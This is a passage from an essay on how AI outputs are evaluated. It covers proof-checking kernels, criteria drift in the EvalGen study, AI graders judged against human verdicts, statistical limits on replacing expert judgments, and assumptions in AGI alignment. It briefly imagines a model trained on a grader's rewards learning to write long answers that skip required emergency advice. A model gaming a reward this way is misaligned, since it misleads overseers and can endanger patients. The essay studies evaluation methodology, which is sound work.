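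People also still judge proof-checking software by individual cases. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows a tiny proof of the theorem with the marks Lean uses for a successful check. The theorem is true, so the proof's conclusion gave no reason for suspicion, but Ilunga, who works for the security company Trail of Bits, could see that the proof made no sense. The fault was in a function for handling text, outside the kernel.

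So people are methodists when they check proofs, since they let the kernel overrule their own verdicts. They judge the kernel itself as particularists, relying on cases such as "`False` has no proof", and a single counterexample is enough to make them change its code. Those cases are far more certain than the proofs people want to check, and recognizing them takes no expertise in finite groups or number theory. This is a large practical advantage over SWE-bench's tests, where nobody had an equally obvious sign that a test was wrong.

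A machine-checked proof does not answer Sextus, who would ask why anyone should accept its axioms. But Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, so people who disagree about them can at least see where they disagree. A mathematician who rejects the axiom of choice, for example, can check whether a theorem's proof depends on it. The list describes only the proof Lean checked. At Artificial Wasteland, a new release of Lean added the axiom of choice to the lists for eight theorems whose files had not changed, because Lean's own library now proved some basic facts differently.

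### Which AI outputs the method suits

A kernel can check an AI system's output only if someone can state in advance, in a formal language, what would make the output correct. Mathematical theorems are the clearest example. A kernel can also check a numerical answer if the system submits a formal proof that the answer is right, in which case the evaluator doesn't need a reference answer.

Formal proof can verify some properties of software. De Moura describes an AI system that converted zlib, a data compression library, into Lean and proved that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original, at every compression level. The new library also passed zlib's existing tests, but ordinary testing could never try every input. However, a program that stored the data without making it any smaller could satisfy the same theorem. Users also want smaller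 files, so someone has to either add that requirement to the formal statement or test it separately.

Many coding tasks do not fully specify what the user wants. In the SWE-bench task about negative hours, engineers could reasonably disagree about whether the fix should also cover negative minutes. A kernel could verify a patch against either answer, but the engineers would have to choose one first.

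The method suits outputs about the world even less. An AI system can prove that a dose follows from a formula and a patient's weight, but not that the scales were accurate or that the patient needed the drug. And nobody has a formal definition of a helpful reply or a good summary. People can often recognize one when they read it, but may not know beforehand exactly what they are looking for.

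## The EvalGen study of people who write criteria while grading

Companies that build products on language models often have to grade outputs without a specification of what a good one is. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners try to write criteria for such a task. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading the outputs kept changing their criteria. The researchers call this criteria drift, and it is a small, observed instance of Montaigne's wheel.

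### Nine people and a hundred tweets

The practitioners used EvalGen, a tool that the researchers had built. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the prompt that produced the outputs and suggests criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to.
2. For each criterion, GPT-4 writes several candidate checks that pass or fail an output. Some are short programs and others are instructions for an AI grader.
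3. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad.
4. For each criterion, the tool keeps the check that agrees best with the user's marks.

The outputs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a now outdated OpenAI model. Its instructions were to pick out up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets, describe each entity in a sentence and leave out hashtags. The participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked. Six began with criteria that the tool generated, and one wrote a criterion before asking the tool for more. The other two first graded between 5 and 10 outputs, and one of them said doing so had helped them find rules that were not in the prompt. A participant who had started from generated criteria said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

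Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two people, for example, had a criterion that entities should be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output with an entity that wasn't one. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that some outputs contained "#Nike" and others "Nike", and became unsure what the rule about hashtags should exclude. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Several people wanted to go back and change earlier grades.

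Participants also disagreed with each other. One wanted Nike left out if it appeared in the tweet only as a hashtag, while another wanted the name without the # symbol. The tool gave both of them the same program, which looked for the # character and matched only the second person's grades. The nine participants were asked whether the checks agreed with their grades, and their answers ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4. According to Shankar and colleagues, confidence was low mainly because people were still unsure of their own criteria.

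The researchers conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before judging outputs. That is a lot to infer from nine people, one old model and essentially one task (one participant switched to sentiment analysis). The participants were also working on someone else's task, and people may have firmer views about their own products. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) saw the same thing with 12 other practitioners and four tasks, including patient triage and essay scoring. One practitioner wondered, "Are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" This makes it less likely that the tweets were a special case, although three members of the EvalGen team also worked on the later study.

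*Machine Teaching* (2017) had already described the same thing, under the name "concept evolution," in people who label examples for a learning program. Someone collecting web pages about gardening might include botanical gardens at first and later decide to exclude them. The paper suggests labeling botanical gardens as a separate group, so that the labeler can later move them all at once instead of relabeling each page.

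### A separate test of the checks

Shankar and colleagues also compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that chooses criteria without asking anyone. The nine participants did not take part in this test. Two of the researchers graded every output, and the team chose EvalGen's criteria. The two sets of outputs were 100 product descriptions for online shoppers and the information a model had extracted from 84 transcripts of doctor-patient calls.

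Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the checks mark as failures, and the false-failure rate is the share of good outputs that they mark as failures. Better checks have higher coverage and a lower false-failure rate.

| | Product descriptions, EvalGen | Product descriptions, SPADE | Medical transcripts, EvalGen | Medical transcripts, SPADE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checks | 4 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
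| Coverage | 73% | 49% | 33% | 33% |
| False-failure rate | 39% | 39% | 10% | 10% |

On the product descriptions, EvalGen's checks caught about 36 of the 49 bad outputs, compared with 24 for SPADE. They also wrongly rejected about 20 of the 51 good ones, which would be too many for most uses. On the medical transcripts, each tool caught only 9 of the 27 bad outputs, though EvalGen needed fewer checks.

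The improvement may not be due entirely to human choice of criteria, because the two tools also select their checks differently. EvalGen was at a disadvantage, since it had only 16 grades for each dataset while SPADE had all of them. But the people who chose EvalGen's criteria belonged to the team whose grades counted as correct, so some agreement between the criteria and the grades is unsurprising. The grades also stayed fixed throughout, so the test could not measure how well EvalGen handles a grader who changes their mind.

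### Discovery, change or overfitting

At least three things could explain why participants relaxed "all" to "most". They may never have minded an occasional common noun but worded the criterion badly at first, and so discovered a standard they already held. They may have minded at first and then changed their standard. Or they may have fitted the rule to the outputs they saw, and would have written a different one after seeing others. Machine learning researchers call this last problem overfitting, in which a system learns quirks of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones. Evaluators need to know which happened, because discovery makes the later criteria better than the earlier ones, while overfitting makes them worse.

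Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, separated the stages more cleanly than the EvalGen study did. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used a dietitian or tutor. Each person read a request, such as one about diet for a woman with Crohn's disease, and wrote criteria for a good answer before seeing any answers. They then saw three AI-written answers and could revise their criteria or add more. Five language models went through the same two stages.

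Some of the additions look like discovery. One dietitian added a rule against recommending the paleo diet or carb cycling after an answer recommended them. She presumably already knew what was wrong with these diets but had not thought to mention them. People also added criteria about information that the answers left out, and noticing an omission requires a standard that did not come from the answer. The language models added no such criteria.

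Other additions look more like overfitting. After reading an answer that began by calling a cereal a poor choice, one dietitian required answers to say right away whether a product was ideal. Experts, lay people and models all began to ask for features that the answers happened to have, such as bullet points and an encouraging tone. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand until they had seen some answers, when they wrote an average of 4.2 each. Szymanski and colleagues leave open how much of this was genuine drift. They recommend that experts write their criteria before they see any outputs and review the outputs later if there is money for it.

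That seems sensible, because it preserves a record of what the experts wanted before the answers could influence them. But the convergence may also come from discovery, since a dietitian could have taken clarity for granted until she read an unclear answer. Everyone in each field saw the same three answers, so the study cannot show whether different answers would have led to different criteria. Assigning answers at random would help settle this. A second group that spent the extra time thinking, without seeing any answers, would show how many of the added criteria came from having more time.

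Evaluators can also test for overfitting by freezing their criteria and applying them to new material. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fixed its labels for kinds of model response after examining 20 items in each category, then applied them to the remaining 80. Catch-all labels, for responses that fit no other label, covered 10.8 percent of responses to the original items and 9.1 percent of responses to the new ones, so the labels seem to have suited both sets about equally well. A new model might still fail in ways that have no label. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a tool that searches for such failures by generating responses meant to satisfy the current rubric, looking for defects in them and turning those defects into new criteria.

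The best evidence that standards can change comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, call it a tie or say that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines 1.26 million votes on models that stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1 percent. It also rose among returning voters, as far as network addresses can identify them. In 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often at the end as at the start. The changes in the prompts and the website that the researchers could measure did not account for the trend.

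Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether voters began to demand more or looked more closely and noticed more faults. Closer scrutiny would be nearer to discovery than to a change of standard. Either way, the Arena voters became stricter as the models around them improved, whereas the two EvalGen participants became more lenient after seeing a weak model's mistakes. Both groups may have been adjusting to the quality of output they had got used to.

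Some changes of grade may mean very little, because a person can give a different grade on a different day without having changed their criteria. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The two ratings agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The average rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could easily be chance, and there was no significant change in how much weight the raters gave to originality, clarity and other qualities. "Drifts" may therefore be too strong a word for this result.

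Regrading an unchanged item helps correct for shifts in grading, whatever their cause. Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI evaluator to the first round of ratings, and the ideas it then selected scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones. Since the unchanged idea had gained 0.44, the higher scores were not evidence of improvement. On Chatbot Arena, correcting for the trend with other pairs of unchanged models reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19. Such corrections keep a standard constant, but they cannot show that it was the right one.

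### How far this resembles reflective equilibrium

The EvalGen participants revised both grades and criteria, as people do in reflective equilibrium. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) similarly compares reflective equilibrium to the way developers adjust principles and feedback when they train language models. But the EvalGen participants' grades were often far from Rawls's considered judgments. People said "I guess" as they marked an output, and the button for ending the grading was labelled "I'm Tired". Some stopped because they were satisfied and others because they were tired of grading, and neither result fits the term "equilibrium" well.

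One participant twice marked an output as bad, without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Someone seeking reflective equilibrium would have treated the conflict as a reason to reconsider the earlier grades or the criterion behind them. Grading this way makes the grades look more settled than the grader's opinion is.

The tool itself is closer to particularism, because it uses grades to eliminate checks. A check can overrule a grade only if the user notices the conflict and goes back to change the grade. Suppose a user fails an output in which two of the three entities are proper nouns, then relaxes the criterion and passes another output with the same proportion. No check based on that proportion can agree with both grades, and more grades will not resolve the conflict until the user corrects the first one.

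For some criteria, participants wanted the opposite arrangement. Five said an automatic check could judge certain criteria better than they could. Methodism makes sense for word count, for example, because a program can count the words correctly whatever the grader thinks of the output.

The participants also had little of the background that wide reflective equilibrium draws on. To choose a hashtag rule, it would have helped them to know what the list of entities was for. A company counting mentions of its brand would want "Nike" extracted from "#Nike", while one studying what people write in ordinary sentences might not. The participants could not have worked out which rule to adopt from the outputs alone, however many they graded.

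### Whether a benchmark can define what it measures

Criteria can also shape the systems that people later grade. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys rubrics whose criteria come from models' outputs and past failures, and rubrics that developers use as rewards in training. If developers trained a model to make most of its entities proper nouns, later graders would see mainly outputs of that kind and might never think to ask for more.

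Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, makes a broader claim about benchmarks. Every benchmark relies on assumptions about what an ability consists of. Once researchers treat a high score as proof of the ability, developers build systems to score well, and eventually people understand the ability as whatever the benchmark can detect. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it, but what they want to measure is assumed to stay the same. Kalaitzidis argues that this changes too.

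The paper's one worked example is a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for AI that learns on its own by interacting with the world. They suggest comparing AI systems with people by how many attempts each needs to learn a new task and how many hours of exposure each needs to reach a child's level of language. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could do well on both measures without continually correcting itself from feedback, which one of the theories behind the proposal treats as essential to learning. A better test would be to interrupt the feedback and see whether learning suffers.

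This is a good objection to the two tests, but it shows only that a test and an ability differ now. To show that a benchmark had redefined an ability, someone would have to find that researchers once used the ability's name to mean something else and changed their usage because of the benchmark.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles about benchmarks and found that almost all had a weakness in how they defined an ability, tested it, scored it or drew conclusions. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), citing the same review, adds that more than half of the benchmarks relied on a contested definition or none. If nobody has defined "reasoning", a popular reasoning test may become the definition.

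The coding benchmarks count against the strong form of the claim. If "solving a software issue" had come to mean passing SWE-bench's tests, OpenAI's engineers could not have found that the tests rejected correct patches, and project maintainers would not have turned down many patches that passed. Kalaitzidis could reply that these critics still accepted a deeper assumption, that fixing isolated issues is a fair sample of programming. They may have, but anyone who has worked on a large program can question that assumption too.

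*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) distinguishes abilities from scores and proposes to estimate abilities by applying statistical models to benchmark results. But if all the benchmarks share a mistaken assumption, the estimates will probably share it too.

The votes on Chatbot Arena give Kalaitzidis's claim some support, because people's idea of an acceptable answer seems to have changed as the models did. But the ranking stayed the same in 2024, so the voters' judgment of which answer was better did not simply follow their changing standards. The claim seems most plausible for qualities such as helpfulness, where only other graders can overrule a rubric, and AI systems have influenced their expectations too.

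Kalaitzidis says people should reject his proposed method of designing benchmarks if standard benchmarks predict how systems behave in genuinely new conditions at least as well as criteria derived by his method. That comparison would be useful, but it would test the method and not the claim that benchmarks change what people mean by an ability. It would also require at least one clear example of a system that learns from feedback and one of a system that only appears to, so that an evaluator can find out whether a test separates them. The evaluator could start with a child learning to catch a ball and a thermostat that ignores the temperature.

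## AI graders checked against human judgments

People who want to know whether an AI grader works also start with examples. They write a rubric, have people apply it to a sample of outputs, and measure how often the grader's verdicts match theirs. If it agrees often enough, they let it mark the rest, which may be thousands of outputs that nobody will read. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same workflow as typical, but adds that comparing a grader's scores with a chosen reference tests only one aspect of the scores' validity.

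The procedure uses both of Chisholm's starting points, one after the other. Evaluators are particularists while they are choosing a grader, because they use human verdicts to decide whether it is good. Once they have accepted it, they become methodists and use it to judge cases that no person has judged. Galileo similarly tried his telescope on ships before pointing it at the sky.

A grader's agreement with people on a sample of answers is a reason to trust it on other answers only if the two sets are alike, and using the grader can make them less alike. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that once AI graders matched people well enough on many open-ended tasks, developers used their verdicts to compare models, filter training data and reward models during training. A model trained on a grader's rewards will start to write differently, and the sample that people judged may contain nothing like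 its new answers.

### What the agreement figures measure

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checked AI graders on long research reports. Its benchmark has 101 requests and 2,593 criteria, all written by people. Each criterion has a weight between −5 and 5, with negative weights for faults, and the grader marks it as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Suppose a report satisfies a criterion worth 5, partially satisfies one worth 3 and has a fault worth −2. It earns 5 + 1.5 − 2 = 4.5 of 8 possible points, or 56 percent.

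Sharma and colleagues compared the verdicts of three AI graders with those of nine people on 303 reports from three commercial systems. They measured agreement using macro F1. As an example, suppose a person and a grader have each judged 100 criteria.

| | Person: satisfied | Person: not satisfied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grader: satisfied | 48 | 12 |
| Grader: not satisfied | 12 | 28 |

Precision is the share of the grader's "satisfied" verdicts that the person agreed with, here 48 out of 60. Recall is the share of the person's "satisfied" verdicts that the grader agreed with, also 48 out of 60. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.80. The same calculation for "not satisfied" gives 0.70, and macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two scores, 0.75. Because macro F1 gives both verdicts equal weight, it penalizes a grader that always gives the more common verdict.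 A grader that marked every criterion as satisfied would agree with the person on 60 out of 100, but its macro F1 would be only 0.375.

The three graders scored between 0.72 and 0.76 on yes-or-no grading. A grader with a similar score, like the one in the example, disagrees with people on about one criterion in four. When the researchers allowed partial credit, the scores fell to between 0.53 and 0.57.

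Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad ones. But they produced the yes-or-no verdicts by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", which removed every disagreement between those two verdicts without making the graders any better at reading reports.

The wording of the criteria also mattered. Adding short examples to the criteria raised yes-or-no agreement by 1 to 3 points. When an AI model rewrote the criteria at greater length, agreement fell to between 0.51 and 0.56. Evidence that a grader works with one rubric may therefore not hold after the rubric is rewritten.

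Sometimes a model produces part of the "human" reference. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports on a test suite for code quality in which experts scored 15 of the 54 items. A model calibrated against the experts labeled the other 39, so the agreement figures mostly describe how well one model agrees with another. The paper calls this a real weakness. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, warns that such layers of AI evaluation add uncertainty when they aren't anchored to human verdicts or task results.

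### Agreeing without following the criterion

A grader can match people's verdicts for reasons that have little to do with the criterion. Suppose the criterion for answers to medical questions is "tells the patient when to seek emergency care", and a grader passes every answer longer than 300 words. Long answers tend to cover more, so the grader might match people's verdicts quite well on a sample of 100 answers.

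| | People pass | People fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long answer (grader passes) | 45 | 8 |
| Short answer (grader fails) | 5 | 42 |

The grader agrees with people on 87 of 100 answers, and its macro F1 of 0.87 is higher than that of every grader Sharma and colleagues tested. Reversing the criterion to "does not tell the patient when to seek emergency care" changes all the human verdicts but none of the grader's, so they agree on only 13 answers. Agreement could also fall gradually if a company used this grader's verdicts to reward a model and the model learned to write long answers with no advice about emergencies.

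Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried this kind of reversal on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations with criteria written by clinicians. Their grader was the small model Qwen2.5-7B. They had another model reverse the meaning of criteria for 1,000 conversations, checked the results by hand and ran the grader again on the same answers. Its verdict flipped in 16.8 percent of pairs when Google's Gemma had written the answers, and in 32.2 percent when Meta's Llama had.

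These figures probably make the grader look worse than it was. In most of the pairs (82.4 percent for Gemma and 64.7 percent for Llama), it failed the answer under both versions of the criterion, which is sometimes correct. An answer that never mentions hospitals fails both "tells the patient to go to hospital" and "tells the patient to stay away from hospital". Only a strict negation, as in my example, guarantees that an answer satisfies exactly one version.

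A second experiment, by Bagaria and colleagues, is harder to explain away. They kept the criterion fixed and had a model write two answers, the first meant to satisfy it and the second meant to violate it. The grader passed the first and failed the second in 37.7 percent of 493 pairs, did the opposite in 17.8 percent, and gave both answers the same verdict in the rest. Tossing a coin for each answer would have produced 25, 25 and 50 percent. Some of the answers may not have turned out as intended, although the researchers inspected them.

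Bagaria and colleagues write that limited model capacity does not explain their findings. But they tested only one grader, which is far weaker than the three in Sharma and colleagues' study, so stronger graders may well do better.

Testing a grader on both a criterion and its strict reversal is useful in any case, because evaluators can do it on outputs that no person has judged. An answer cannot both give advice about emergencies and not give it, so a grader that passes the answer on both criteria has made a mistake, even if nobody has checked which verdict is wrong.

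Evaluators who suspect that a grader favors long answers can also correct for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that this helped when people had not favored longer answers, but hurt on a set of summaries where people had scored longer ones higher. It also hurt slightly on a third set, but there the reference ranking came from another AI grader, GPT-4, which also favors detail. In each case, whether a preference for length counted as a bias depended on the reference.

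### How many human verdicts a grader can save

Most evaluation pipelines either treat the grader's output as the truth or patch it with rules of thumb, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). A better approach is to measure the grader's errors and correct for them. Suppose evaluators want to know what share of its answers a new system gets right. The grader marks a very large number of answers, and experts mark a small random sample that the grader marks as well. The estimate is then

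grader's average on the large set + average of (expert verdict − grader verdict) on the sample.

If the grader passes 82 percent of the large set, and the experts pass 8 percentage points more of the sample than the grader does, the estimate is 90 percent. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. The estimate is right on average however biased the grader is, but the small sample limits how precise the correction can be.

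Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, work out how many expert verdicts such methods can save. They prove that adding the grader helps no more than multiplying the number of expert verdicts by 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts' verdicts on the system's answers. This limit holds no matter how many answers the grader marks. They also prove that if the grader agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the system is right, then ρ² is at most one half, so adding the grader helps no more than doubling the number of expert verdicts.

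Suppose the system is right on 900 of 1,000 answers, and the grader agrees with the experts on 90 percent of the right answers and 90 percent of the wrong ones. It passes 810 right answers and 10 wrong ones, or 82 percent of the total, as in the example above. ρ² is then 0.39, so evaluators using the grader would still need about 610 expert verdicts to match the precision of 1,000 expert verdicts alone.

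The saving is modest because the experts now have to measure how often the grader is wrong. The grader and the system are each wrong on 10 percent of the answers, so the grader's error rate is no easier to measure than the system's. The next table keeps the system's accuracy at 90 percent.

| Grader's agreement with experts | Expert verdicts worth up to | Verdicts needed to match 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
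| 80% | 1.2 times as much | 832 |
| 90% | 1.6 times as much | 610 |
| 95% | 2.5 times as much | 395 |
| 99% | 9.7 times as much | 103 |

The factor-of-two limit does not apply to the last two rows, because the grader in those rows is more accurate than the system. This can happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, for example, when a reader looks for the bad step in a finished proof. The limit also assumes yes-or-no scores and a simple random sample, although Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for graders that report probabilities. In their tests with yes-or-no scores, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models graded a much weaker one.

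An AI grader can agree with experts most of the time without reducing the number of expert judgments needed. If experts fail a tenth of a system's answers and the grader fails a random tenth, they agree 82 percent of the time and have the same failure rate, but the grader's verdicts carry no information about which answers are wrong.

A grader's bias can also differ from one system to the next, which in the worst case reverses a ranking. Suppose a grader marks yes-or-no questions against its own answers, and several systems correctly answer every question the grader gets right, plus some it gets wrong. The grader marks those extra correct answers as mistakes, so the best system comes last. FrontierMath's faulty answer key left the ranking of models much the same, but one should expect this only if the models' errors are unrelated to the errors in the key.

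Evaluators need fresh expert verdicts for each of the newest systems, because they cannot check a grader once and keep relying on it. They need almost as many verdicts as they would without a grader.

### When several graders agree

Having several AI graders vote may cost less than collecting human judgments, but their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy when they make the same mistakes. Suppose three graders are each wrong on 20 percent of yes-or-no items. If their errors are independent, they will be unanimous on 52 percent of the items and right on more than 98 percent of those. If they all make the same mistakes, they will be unanimous on every item but right on only 80 percent.

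Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found something closer to the second situation. They compared language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict without writing out any reasoning. One might expect such different designs to make different mistakes. The researchers took 84 of the most confident errors of a decision model called Jev and looked at what the three language models had said about the same items. They had repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0 percent. Independent errors would have produced 50.3 percent. (This baseline allows for shared habits such as marking harshly, because it uses how often each model gives that wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label.)

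The graders agreed with one another more than they did with people on all seven sets of items with graded scales. Combining their verdicts into a jury never clearly improved on the best single grader.

An "error" here is a departure from the human label, and the labels may be at fault. Of the 84 errors, 72 were on items that several people had rated, and the raters had disagreed on 62 of those. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the rubrics that the graders read. In one set of essays by language learners, people put 36 percent of the scores in the top two levels, whereas Jev and the language models put no more than about 4 percent there. The people may have been generous, or they may have known what counts as good for a learner. Agreement among the graders doesn't show which explanation is right, since they would also agree if they had all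 picked up the same habit from similar training data. Giving the graders sample essays for each level would be a better test.

### Outputs that nobody can judge directly

All these checks depend on people being able to judge at least a sample. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, asks what an evaluator can establish about a system that notices things the evaluator misses. Mahran treats an evaluator as sorting items into groups whose members it cannot tell apart, and calls this sorting a partition.

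In the paper's example, each item is a worked solution with a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed, which makes 20 possible solutions. The evaluator reads only the final answer, so it sorts them into ten groups of two. It then gives an "echo test", in which it sends a solution and accepts any reply that looks the same to it. The argument has four steps:

1. The evaluator's verdict cannot depend on a difference it does not notice.
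2. A system that notices every difference the evaluator notices is therefore able to pass, because it can always find a reply that looks right to the evaluator.
3. A system that confuses two items the evaluator can tell apart must reply to both in the same way, so it fails on one of them if the evaluator tries both.
4. Passing on every item therefore shows that the system notices at least as much as the evaluator. It does not show how much more the system notices.

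A system that misreads 8 as 3 will fail. But a system that reads the reasoning and one that ignores it can both pass on all 20 solutions, and this evaluator cannot tell them apart.

The same seems to hold for checking AI graders. If the people who marked the sample looked only at final answers, a grader that detects bad reasoning and one that does not could match their marks equally well. More verdicts of the same kind would not help choose between the graders. A second evaluator who reads only the reasoning would help, because together the two evaluators can tell all 20 solutions apart. Mahran proves that adding an evaluator lets a group distinguish more only if the new evaluator separates a pair that no existing member could. This may partly explain why Rao and Callison-Burch's juries gained so little.

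Mahran acknowledges several limits. Noticing a difference does not show competence, since a program that merely copies its input passes the echo test. Catching every confusion would require trying every item, which is impossible in practice. Real perception is also a matter of degree. A tired reader may notice a flawed step half the time, and it is unclear how well the results carry over to such cases.

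Another objection is that the first step is close to true by definition. It implies that evaluators have blind spots but doesn't help them find any. The limit can also change with how people present the material. Someone who overlooks a gap in a proof may notice it when a correct proof is alongside. Mahran allows for this by counting the pair as a new item, but evaluators who fail to judge outputs one at a time may still succeed by comparing them.

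People can also often use tools to check what they cannot judge unaided. For example, the proof assistant Lean can check a proof too long for anyone to read. On Mahran's account, a person with Lean is a different and sharper evaluator, so Mahran's theorem still holds. But this means that a claim that people cannot judge something is incomplete unless it specifies which tools they have. For a proposed economic policy, there may be no such tool until a country has tried the policy.

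Mahran adds that certifying an evaluator's limits would require a sharper evaluator, which would face the same problem, and so on without end. This is very close to Sextus's regress. Lean's developers could end the regress with a case everyone recognized, that `False` has no proof, but someone evaluating economic policies has no case that clear.

### Choosing assumptions by the cost of error

People may have to make assumptions they cannot check. In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, Worley (2018) applies the problem of the criterion to this situation in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human interests. He is concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He thinks the problem of the criterion probably has no complete solution and that the least bad response is particularism,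 by which he means assuming a few things without proof and reasoning from there.

Nobody can adequately assess how likely these assumptions are to be true, so Worley proposes choosing them by what would happen if they were wrong. He thinks that trusting an alignment method that will fail (a false positive) could be catastrophic, while rejecting one that would have worked (a false negative) would do comparatively little harm. He therefore recommends that, other things being equal, researchers make the assumptions that lead to the fewest false positives.

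Worley first applies this to the question of whether there are moral facts. Suppose Alice wants to be the only person who eats cake, and Bob wants to be the only person who eats pie. An AI system that treated the Golden Rule as a moral fact might reason that because each wants others to go without, each really wants to go without too. It would then keep cake from Alice and pie from Bob. A system that left the question open could learn from their actual preferences, so he recommends building AI systems that do not assume an answer.

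Worley also asks whether AGI will have a mind. Methods that engage with a mind would fail if there were none, while methods that work only on a system's code and behavior do not need it to have one. The rule therefore favors assuming that there is no mind, but Worley recommends assuming that there is one. He argues that people who choose whatever scores best on some measure tend to pick something whose score is too high, so methods that work only on code and behavior will reliably drift away from human values.

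This second case is a problem for the proposal because a belief about which methods are likely to work overrode the rule, and that belief needs support as much as the assumptions did. Even applying the rule requires some idea of how often each assumption would mislead researchers, so Worley still relies on unproved judgments about what is likely. His argument against methods that work on code and behavior also seems to apply to the alternative, since people would still choose whichever way of engaging with a mind appeared to succeed.

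The rule also needs a limit, because someone could avoid every false positive by rejecting every method. Worley assumes that someone will eventually build AGI. If so, rejecting a fairly good method might leave the developers with a worse one, and a false negative could do much more harm than he supposes.

This is also probably not particularism in Chisholm's sense. Moore started from his finger because he was surer of it than of anything that counted against it, whereas Worley uses a general rule about risk to choose the assumption that would do the least damage if it were false. That is closer to methodism, and choosing an assumption cautiously does not make it more likely to be true.

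Weighing errors by how much harm they do still makes sense when people can count the errors. A company that screens medical answers can set its AI grader to fail anything doubtful and have doctors check a random sample of the answers that pass. If doctors could not recognize a dangerous answer, the company could make the grader even stricter, but it would not know how many dangerous answers were getting through.
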